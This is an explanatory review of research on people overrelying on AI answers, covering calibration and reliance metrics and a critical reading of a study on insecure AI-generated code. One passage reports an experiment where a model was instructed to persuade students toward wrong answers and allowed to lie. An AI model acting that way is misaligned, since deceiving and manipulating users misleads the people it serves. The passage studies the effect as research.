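# Overreliance on AI answers: does users' confidence track the accuracy of what they copy?

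## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI's answer?

Overreliance on AI means adopting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. The problem is older than chatbots, but assistants such as ChatGPT have made it more important. They run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. People can also be confident in the wrong answers they adopt, so researchers also study calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are correct.

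Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people over video calls as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if Sue put one grain on the first square and doubled the amount on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, so its answer was wrong. One participant, who used chatbots daily, at first judged the answer correct, then checked sources, saw the error and submitted the right number.

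Suppose this participant had stopped a minute earlier, pasted ChatGPT's number into the answer box and rated their confidence at 6 on the study's scale of 1 to 7. Pasting the number is an act of *reliance*, which is what a person does with an AI's answer, whether they adopt, edit or reject it. The 6 is a rating of *confidence in one's own answer*, which is how likely the person thinks it is that their final answer is correct. That rating depends on *confidence in the AI's answer*, which is how likely they think it is that this particular reply is correct. A daily user presumably also has some *trust* in ChatGPT, a general attitude towards the AI that researchers usually measure by questionnaire.

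### How the four come apart

When someone pastes an AI's answer unchanged, their confidence in the AI's answer and their confidence in their own are almost the same judgement, because the two answers are identical. The two kinds of confidence differ once the person edits or rejects the AI's answer. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is 80% sure of their own "no" can give the AI's "yes" at most a 20% chance of being right. Kim and colleagues saw this difference in their sessions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants rejected it in four of them. In those four cases, confidence in the final answer averaged 5.61 out of 7, although the participants had decided that ChatGPT was mistaken.

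Users' trust in AI often doesn't match their reliance on it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, an internal attitude, from reliance, an observable action. A person can act against that attitude for ordinary reasons. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They described AI as "terrible at math" and also as the "only option" for someone stuck at 2 AM.

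People can adopt an AI's answer even when they rate the AI as unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four, and the students learned the correct answer after every conversation. At the end they rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen the fifth question to be the one each student was least sure about, which made the students easier to sway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found only a loose link between what people report and what they do. Self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with people's actual tendency to follow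 its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

Confidence can also rise without accuracy improving. Across all the groups in the same experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of the rise may not be due to the conversation, since people who answer their least certain question a second time will probably report more confidence whatever happens in between. The adviser also always argued against the student's first answer and was right about half the time, so following it could not have improved the group's score, and the students had no good reason to become so much more confident.

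### Four outcomes

An AI's answer is right or wrong, and the user follows it or does not. That gives four outcomes:

| | User adopts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance, if the user ends with a wrong answer |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The condition on underreliance matters for open tasks, where a user may discard a correct reply and still reach a correct result another way. On a yes-or-no question it makes no difference, since rejecting the right answer leaves only the wrong one. A user who rejects a wrong answer from the AI may still replace it with a mistake of their own.

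In the first round of the ChatGPT sessions, participants kept a wrong first reply in 9 of 13 cases, which Kim and colleagues counted as overreliance. They failed to keep a right one in 1 of 34 cases, which counted as underreliance. The study had 16 participants, so these figures illustrate the two categories but cannot support much more.

One weakness of the table is that it ignores what the user believed beforehand. Suppose someone already thinks Paris has hosted more Olympics than Tokyo, and a chatbot then says the same. Nobody can tell whether that person relied on the AI or merely agreed with it, so a stricter scheme from Schemmer and colleagues, described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), excludes such cases. It considers only cases where either the user's first answer or the AI's answer is correct, but not both, and it defines overreliance as giving up a correct first answer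 for the AI's incorrect one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simpler count, ten used the stricter one, and two used a third scheme that measures whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

The choice of definition affects what a reported rate measures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams made up of people and AIs, the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started with the right answer, while teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. The 1.7% excludes cases where a team started with a wrong answer and then accepted a wrong suggestion. People mostly consult an assistant about things they do not know, and under the stricter definition, someone who did not start with a correct answer can never be counted as overrelying. The broader definition,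 adopting a wrong AI answer, therefore suits copied answers better.

A user can score well without relying on an AI appropriately. If an AI answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts every answer, the user ends with 90 correct answers, ten cases of overreliance and no underreliance, but has not distinguished any good answer from a bad one. Accepting each answer may still have been reasonable at those odds. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to judging reliance by accuracy alone, though accuracy was the most common measure in their sample, used in 16 of the 22 studies. They favour the view that appropriate reliance requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

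### Why confidence matters as well

Two people may paste the same wrong answer, one certain of it and the other doubtful. Both count as the same mistake in the table. But confidence affects what people do before they act on an answer, and the doubtful person is more likely to look the matter up, ask a colleague, or say "I don't know" instead of submitting anything.

Suppose an error would take 100 minutes to repair and a 10-minute check would certainly catch it. Checking saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. A user who is 95% confident in an answer expects to lose 5 minutes by not checking, and so skips the check. If answers of that kind are right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and skipping the check was a bad decision, though it was sensible given what the user believed. Overconfidence does harm by leading users to skip checks they should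 make. Too little confidence also wastes time, because users verify answers that were fine.

Checking sources appeared to help in the ChatGPT sessions. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. But in the first round, participants' confidence would not have helped them decide which answers to check. Those who kept a wrong answer reported an average confidence of 6.15, compared with 5.97 for those who kept a right one. The difference and the sample are too small to conclude that people feel surer when they are wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse.

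*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs record what users say next but show little of their private beliefs or later decisions. Researchers therefore have to ask users how sure they are.

### Two older lines of research

Psychologists first studied overreliance in cockpits and control rooms, where people supervise machines that are usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and distinguished two phenomena. *Automation complacency* is a failure to monitor the automation, and it occurs when operators' manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. *Automation bias* occurs when people use imperfect decision aids. It leads to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on a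 wrong recommendation. Pasting a chatbot's false answer is an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey found both phenomena in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They attributed both largely to attention, which suggests that a user who pastes a wrong answer may never have examined it.

The other line of research studies advice between people, and it found nearly the opposite problem, that people give advice too little weight. Its standard experiment, the judge-advisor design, goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A "judge" gives a first answer, receives an adviser's answer, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events and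 paid them a bonus for accuracy. A sample question asks when the Suez Canal first opened; the judge has guessed 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Yaniv measured how far judges moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two, and found an average of 0.27. In the Suez example, moving that far would give a final answer of 1885. Averaging the two estimates would give 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date of 1869.

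Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, count this discounting of advice among the most robust results in the field. People give more weight to better advice, and taking independent, well-meant advice makes them more accurate, but they take too little of it. Yaniv and Kleinberger wrote in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

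### Advice that arrives as finished text

Yaniv's account of discounting may help explain why people discount a fellow student's estimate but paste a chatbot's paragraph. In this account, people can recall the evidence for their own opinion but see only the adviser's number, not the reasoning behind it. With a chatbot, this is often reversed, because the reply includes reasons and the person asking has few of their own.

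Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in a later experiment with 420 students. The AI challenged the answer each student was most confident about, which was correct. 17% of students switched to the wrong answer when the AI gave only a one-line hint naming it as correct, and 42% switched when the AI could discuss the question with them. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, so the figures do not describe an ordinary assistant, but they do show that a false answer can persuade many more people when the AI argues for it.

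In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas people at home usually ask the AI first. Without an answer of their own, they have nothing to weigh the advice against, so experiments that require one may well understate how much AI advice people adopt.

A chatbot's reply can be copied as the finished work, whereas a judge who hears "1830" must still produce an estimate. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that a quarter of the plans people submitted after receiving AI advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 1% of those written without advice. People who relied more on the advice had larger increases in confidence in the AI and, surprisingly, in themselves, even though they had contributed less.

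Liu and colleagues note that large amounts of generated text are also harder to check and lead users to mistake fluency and length for accuracy. They gave 77 participants an assistant with planted errors, which are false statements inserted to see who passes them on. In one task the participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the assistant offered 20 false details, such as incorrect admission prices. Those who kept many of the errors tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who kept few pasted one to three times and sometimes revised what they had pasted. This is a correlation, and careless people may simply paste more and also keep more errors. The task also shows why it is hard to label a user's response to a page of text as just "followed" or "rejected". A traveller who removes six of the false details and keeps fourteen has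 rejected some of the advice and overrelied on the rest, and a single confidence rating for the itinerary would combine the two.

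## How is the match between confidence and correctness measured?

To compare confidence with correctness, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and how likely the user thought it was to be right. An itinerary with fourteen false details left in it can't be scored this way until someone splits it into separate claims, so experiments on calibration usually ask questions with one correct answer.

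Suppose three users each copy ten answers from a chatbot, and six of each user's ten answers are correct. After each answer, the user states the probability that it is correct.

- User A says 80% every time.
- User B says 70% for each of the six correct answers and 45% for each of the four wrong ones.
- User C says 60% every time.

All three have an accuracy of 60%, since they copied everything. They differ only in their confidence.

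### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy:

Overconfidence = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ aᵢ

N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the user's confidence in answer i on a scale from 0 to 1, and aᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. User A's overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and user C's is zero. User B's average confidence is also 60%, so B's overconfidence is zero too. However, B's confidence is 30 points too low on six correct answers and 45 points too high on four wrong ones, and these errors cancel in the average.

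A quicker way to measure overconfidence is to ask participants for a single estimate at the end. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave participants logic questions in batches of six. After each batch, they asked participants how many they thought they had got right and subtracted the true number. But one estimate per batch cannot distinguish B from C, because both would say "six out of ten". In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) make this objection to single ratings in general and recommend collecting a confidence rating for each answer.

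### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling in this way. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, for example 40–50%, 50–60% and so on. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

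ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

The sum is over the bins, where bin m has nₘ answers with average confidence confₘ and accuracy accₘ. All of user A's answers fall in one bin with a gap of 0.20, so A's ECE is 0.20. User C's ECE is zero. User B has 60% of answers in a bin with a gap of 0.30 and 40% in a bin with a gap of 0.45, so B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.36, the worst of the three.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how well people's confidence in a language model's answers matched the accuracy of those answers. They point out that a high ECE can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It therefore helps to report overconfidence as well.

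ECE also depends on the width of the bins. If a single bin covered everything from 40% to 80%, user B's ECE would drop from 0.36 to zero. Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Someone who says 60% for ten answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated, but will often get five or seven right by luck, so their ECE will average about 0.12. Steyvers and colleagues gave each participant 40 questions and still considered the data too sparse for individual scores, so they calculated ECE for whole groups. But pooling can hide individual miscalibration. If one person says 80% and is right 60% of the time, and another says 80% and is always right, together they look perfectly calibrated.

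### AUC

AUC measures discrimination, which is whether people are more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the correct answer received more confidence. Ties count as half:

AUC = (W + ½T) / (P × Q)

P and Q are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, W is the number of pairs in which the user was more confident in the correct answer, and T is the number of ties. Each of the three users has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. User B was more confident in the correct answer in all 24, so B's AUC is 1.0. Users A and C each have 24 ties, which gives 12/24 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Someone who was more confident in wrong answers would score below 0.5.

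The rule for ties matters because ties are common when people can choose among only five or seven ratings. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so taken literally it would give A and C a score of zero.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, researchers set a confidence threshold and plot the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeat this for every threshold. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, the area under the curve equals the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

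### Which of the three is best off?

| | Overconfidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A: 80% on all | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| User B: 70% on correct, 45% on wrong | 0 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| User C: 60% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

User C is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to check. If C has time to check four of the ten, C must pick at random and will find 1.6 of the four errors on average. User B has the worst ECE but can find all four errors by checking the four answers rated 45%.

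Calibration still matters, because it affects whether checking seems worthwhile at all. Suppose again that each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. If a check takes 50 minutes, it saves time on average only when an error is more likely than not. B checks the four doubtful answers and spends 200 minutes, while A and C check nothing and lose 400. If a check takes 25 minutes, it saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 25%. B and C then check everything and spend 250 minutes each, while A, who puts the chance of error at 20%, checks nothing and loses 400. B spends 150 of those 250 minutes checking correct answers, because B was only 70% confident in them.

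A person can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still be badly overconfident. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who is right 60% of the time and rates every correct answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. This person's AUC is 1.0, but their average confidence is 86%, so their overconfidence is 26 points and their ECE is 0.38. Such a user would skip most of the checks worth making.

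The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)², and lower is better. User B scores 0.135, C scores 0.24 and A scores 0.28. Fleming and Lau describe how to split the score into the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for "resolution", which is how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. The outcome variance is 0.24 for all three users. B has a calibration penalty of 0.135 and a resolution credit of 0.24, A has a penalty of 0.04 and no credit, and C has neither. The order B, C, A seems sensible here, but the score alone does not show whether a person's problem is calibration or discrimination, and the two probably need different remedies.

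Overconfidence and ECE also depend on which questions the experimenters choose. Steyvers and colleagues selected 350 multiple-choice questions to cover GPT-3.5's range of confidence fairly evenly, and the model answered 55% of them correctly. A participant who reported 80% confidence in every answer, because chatbots had usually been right before, would be 25 points overconfident on these questions but might be well calibrated in everyday use. Experiments with planted errors have the same limitation, because the researchers set the accuracy. AUC does not change simply because a sample contains more wrong answers.

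### Adjusting for difficulty: meta-d′

AUC depends on how hard the task is for the person. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options. This person's correct answers are luck, so no amount of insight could make them more confident in those answers. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones *metacognitive sensitivity*, and meta-d′ (read "meta-d-prime") is a measure of it that takes task performance into account. It builds on d′, which measures how well someone distinguishes two alternatives, such as true and false statements, relative to the noise in their judgement. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater, who loses none of the evidence behind each choice, would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings for right and wrong answers as the person did. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives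 *metacognitive efficiency*. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that the person lost 30% of the evidence behind their choices when rating their confidence. The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is close to zero, so some researchers use the difference between meta-d′ and d′ instead. The method assumes that people chose between alternatives using their own evidence. Someone who pastes a chatbot's paragraph has made no such choice, so AUC suits copied answers better.

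### Measures of reliance

Researchers use a separate set of measures for what people do with the AI's answer, which the measures above don't record. He and colleagues define the *agreement fraction* as the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) calculates an *overreliance rate*, which is how often people's final answers are wrong when the AI is wrong, and an *underreliance rate*, which is how often their final answers are wrong when the AI is right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two measures on the stricter scheme described earlier. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people with a wrong first answer end up with the right one when the AI offers it. *Relative self-reliance*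 (RSR) is how often people with a right first answer keep it when the AI is wrong.

Suppose someone answers 20 yes-no questions alone, sees the AI's answers and then gives final ones. The AI is right on 14 questions. The person's first answers are right on eight of those 14 and on four of the other six. The person keeps every answer the AI agrees with. They disagree on ten questions, and the person switches to the AI's answer on four of the six where the AI is right and three of the four where it is wrong.

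| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 17/20 = 85% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 7/10 = 70% |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong final answers after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 5/6 = 83% |
| Underreliance rate | Wrong final answers after right advice ÷ all right advice | 2/14 = 14% |
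| RAIR | Own errors corrected with right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 4/6 = 67% |
| RSR | Right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 1/4 = 25% |

The agreement and switch fractions measure how strongly the AI influenced a person, but not whether that influence was good. Raees and Papangelis, who make this criticism, found each fraction in eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed. RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both.

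A combined score can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations next to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants reject wrong advice. Participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

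Studies also calculate "overreliance" in different ways. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) counts the cases in which a participant changes a correct decision to an incorrect one, and divides by all cases. By that definition, the person in the table overrelied in 3 of 20 cases, or 15%, instead of 83%. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same three cases by the ten initial disagreements, which gives 30%. All three figures are valid, so comparing rates across papers requires checking the denominator first. On questions with more than two options, Ma and colleagues' formula would also count someone as overrelying if they rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose a different wrong one.

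The denominators can also be very small. The AI in He and colleagues' study gave wrong advice on two of the six questions in each batch, so a participant's RSR for a batch was based on at most two answers, and on none if the participant's initial answers to both were wrong. In Ma and colleagues' study, the AI got five of 20 predictions wrong, so each person's overreliance rate could only be a multiple of 20%. Individual scores are therefore not very informative, though averages over many participants still are.

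When people revise AI text, as with the Copenhagen itinerary, researchers need to know how much of the AI's wording remains. Edit distance is one way to measure this.

#### Confidence-weighted accuracy

Ki and colleagues also used a score that combines accuracy and confidence. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether a Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5. *Confidence-weighted accuracy* adds a fifth of the rating for each correct decision, subtracts it for each wrong one, and averages the results:

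CWA = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × rᵢ/5

Here rᵢ is the rating, and sᵢ is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The score ranges from −1 to +1, and someone who is always wrong and always gives a 5 scores −1.

The formula does not quite support Ki and colleagues' description of high scores as accurate decisions with well-calibrated confidence. Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise the score just by reporting higher confidence. For example, someone with six correct decisions out of ten scores 0.12 by rating their confidence in every decision as 3, and 0.20 by rating it as 5. With the Brier score, by contrast, people get the best result on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Ki and colleagues' score also rises faster than accuracy even when confidence stays the same. When a decision rated 4 changes from wrong to right, its contribution rises by 1.6, from −0.8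 to +0.8, while the number of correct decisions rises by one. Ki and colleagues found that feedback on the translations improved this score more than it improved accuracy, and concluded that feedback was especially good at producing well-calibrated decisions, but part of that difference would have appeared even if nobody's confidence had changed.

### What happens when people answer first

To calculate the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR, researchers need people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Without that first answer, researchers can still calculate the agreement fraction and the rates that Ma and colleagues use, but they cannot tell whether people relied on the AI or merely agreed with it, as in the Olympics example. They can also compare a group that has the AI with a group that does not, which shows the average effect on accuracy but not which answers changed.

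When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can also measure their confidence at that point. Ma and colleagues had 94 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, state their confidence, look at an AI's prediction and then decide. People with a higher ECE on their first predictions tended to have higher rates of both underreliance (a correlation of 0.40) and overreliance (0.34). This fits the idea that people who misjudge their own ability also misjudge when to accept help. But people who are bad at the task would produce much the same pattern, because their low accuracy widens the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, and also leads to more wrong final answers, which count toward both rates.

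Answering before seeing the AI's advice can change the behaviour under study, since people who must commit to an answer have to think about the question. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), described by He and colleagues, used this step as a treatment. It was one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which are interruptions that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. The other two were showing the advice only on request and making people wait for it. Together, the three reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. The standard procedure for measuring overreliance therefore includes a step that has also been used to reduce it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants answered first, and the submit button was disabled for 30 seconds on each task. The delay was meant to ensure careful work, but it may also have reduced overreliance.

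Commitment may matter as well as thought, because people who have stated an answer may not want to abandon it. In Ki and colleagues' study, participants kept their first decision more often than they changed it, whether it was right or wrong. Having good reasons for their first decisions could also explain this, though they were judging translations into a language they barely knew. Researchers can test for such effects by comparing participants who answer first with participants who see the AI's answer immediately. Only four of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a condition in which the advice appeared with the question.

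### Why a 6 out of 7 cannot be too high

Many studies ask for confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 instead of as a probability. Fleming and Lau explain that researchers can't prove such a rating too high or too low, because a rating of 4, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. They can check a stated probability, because about 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 should be correct.

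The ratings can be converted into percentages in several ways. Dividing a 6 by 7 gives 86%, while setting 1 to 0% and 7 to 100% gives 83%. On a yes-no question, where the lowest rating presumably means a coin toss, setting 1 to 50% and 7 to 100% gives 92%. If a person rates their answers 6 and 88% of them are correct, they are underconfident by the first two conversions and overconfident by the third. Confidence-weighted accuracy also uses a conversion of this kind. It divides the rating by 5, so "very unconfident" becomes 0.2.

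Ratings can still show discrimination, because AUC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If user B had given 5 to the correct answers and 3 to the wrong ones, B's AUC would still be 1.0. Calculating AUC separately for each person, as Steyvers and colleagues did, is safer because people use scales differently. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that participants are free to favour the lower or upper end of the scale. Suppose a cautious person gives 3 to a right answer and 2 to a wrong one, and a bold person gives 7 and 6. Each has an AUC of 1.0, but pooling their ratings lowers it to 0.75, because the bold person's wrong answer is rated higher than the cautious person's right one.

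Researchers can also use ratings to compare groups. If people randomly assigned to see long answers give higher ratings than those assigned short ones, but are no more accurate, then length raised confidence without improving accuracy. The higher ratings were not necessarily too high, because the group with short answers may have been underconfident. Similarly, researchers can't convert the average rating of 6.15 out of 7 for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' ChatGPT sessions into a number of points of overconfidence.

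A probability scale also has to fit the type of question. Ma and colleagues gave participants two options and a slider from 50% to 100%, and told them that anyone less than 50% sure of one option should choose the other. User B's 45% would make no sense on that scale, but it is reasonable for a copied answer to an open question, where there may be many other possible answers and the user has no better one.

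## Did programmers who copied AI code know when it was insecure?

As far as the experiments can show, programmers who copied AI code mostly did not know when it was insecure, but those who worked without AI often misjudged their code too. Insecure code can still work perfectly. For example, a website that stores passwords as plain text will log its users in correctly, and nothing on the screen will show the programmer the problem.

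The best-known evidence comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022). It was an early attempt to measure, in the same people, how much AI code they copied, how much their final code differed from the AI's, whether the final code was secure, and how confident they were in it.

### Five tasks with and without Codex

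The participants were mostly students at two US universities, plus a few professional programmers. Of the 47 who completed the study, 33 had an AI assistant and 14 did not. The researchers assigned people at random but gave more of them the assistant to learn more about how people use it. The assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Participants could type requests in a panel beside the editor and copy the results. Everyone could search the web, and the instructions described the tasks as security-related.

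Participants had up to two hours for six tasks, one of which Perry and colleagues later dropped because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded each answer on whether the code did its job and, separately, on how secure it was. On the message-signing task, for example, an answer was "secure" if it had no security mistakes and "partially secure" if its only mistake was a poor source of random numbers, which can help an attacker work out the secret key. The raters agreed well on security, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they disagreed, three of the researchers discussed the answer and decided by majority.

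These are the fully secure answers, with counts worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Task | AI group (33 people) | Control group (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

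The AI group did worse on every task except the one in C. Its lead on that task means little, because none of its seven secure answers did everything the task required. One left out the commas, three printed the number instead of returning it, and three did not work.

One encryption answer shows how an omission by the AI can mislead a user. The assistant's code encrypted the text correctly but did not return the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant concluded that the tag was unnecessary and submitted an answer without it. The participant had programmed for 48 years, longer than anyone else in the study, and had taken a security class.

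### How strong is the evidence that AI made the code less secure?

The evidence that the AI assistant made code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the AI group's code as "significantly less secure", but when Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 5.6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The best estimate is that access to the AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, with a 95% confidence interval from a cut of about 72% to no effect.

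The results for single tasks are also fragile. The signing result, 3% against 21%, compares one person with three. Perry and colleagues report p = 0.039 from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts, and Fisher's exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.07. The typical mistake on this task, a poor source of randomness, was also about equally common in both groups, with 61% of the AI group and 64% of the control group graded "partially secure".

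The paper's text and results table give different figures for the database task. In the text, 36% of answers with AI and 7% without were open to SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database hidden in ordinary input (p = 0.041). In the table, the share without AI is 21%, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance.

The encryption task provides the best evidence of harm. In that task, 17 of 33 people with AI wrote insecure code, compared with 2 of 14 without. Some of the insecure code in the AI group used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another. Even this effect (p = 0.018 in the adjusted analysis) missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were running several tests. The control group was also more experienced, with a median of six years of programming compared with four in the AI group, and adjusting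 for experience may not fully correct for that difference in so small a sample.

### What participants believed about their code

For each task, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely." The AI group's average was higher on all five tasks, including the four where its answers were less often secure. People with insecure answers also tended to be surer of them if they had used AI. On the encryption task, AI users with insecure answers gave an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for their counterparts in the control group. By the paper's grades, however, only two people in the control group wrote insecure encryption code, so the 2.0 is probably an average of two ratings.

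The AI group also rated the statement "I trusted the AI to produce secure code" for each task, which comes closer to measuring confidence in the AI's answer. On the file task, people with insecure answers gave an average rating of 4.0, and people with secure answers gave 1.5. On the signing task the averages were 3.53 and 1.0, although the 1.0 came from a single person. People with insecure answers also gave higher average ratings on the other three tasks.

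These ratings suggest that people trusted the AI's code most when it was least secure. But participants gave their ratings after finishing the work. Someone who had noticed a flaw and rewritten the code would report low trust, so low trust may have resulted from careful checking instead of causing it.

The agreement ratings that Perry and colleagues collected suggest that people with AI were more confident than the control group that their code was secure, although it was not more secure. This finding is tentative because the paper reports the average ratings without a significance test. Perry and colleagues did not calculate calibration, which can't be done with agreement ratings like these.

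Part of the explanation may be that participants tested whether their code worked and were reassured when it did. One participant received signing code that lacked a line needed to load a library. The participant found the omission from the error message, fixed it, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests checked only correctness, so they could not expose the security flaw. Another participant was unsure about a requirement for the encryption key and decided, "I'll trust my AI for now".

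### Who copied, and did editing help?

The software recorded each time a participant copied an AI output into the editor. This table shows the share of outputs that participants copied:

| Task | No security experience | Security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Files | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

People with security experience copied much less on the encryption and database tasks, but not on the others. Only ten of the 33 participants with AI access had taken a security class, so a few individuals could have produced these differences. The copying rates are percentages of AI outputs, not of people, so someone who made the average 4.6 requests per task and copied one output per task would have a rate of about 22%.

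The copying log also misses much of the AI's influence, because people can retype the AI's code or borrow its approach without pressing "copy". On the file task, participants copied only about 5% of outputs, but two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and found that the AI had contributed to the most common mistake for 73% of the AI group. The mistake was ignoring symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead out of the permitted folder.

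Perry and colleagues therefore also measured the edit distance between each final answer and the closest AI output, roughly the number of characters someone would have to change to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. They report that 87% of secure answers "required significant edits", while insecure and partially secure answers varied widely in edit distance. The 87% figure does not show that editing AI code makes it secure.

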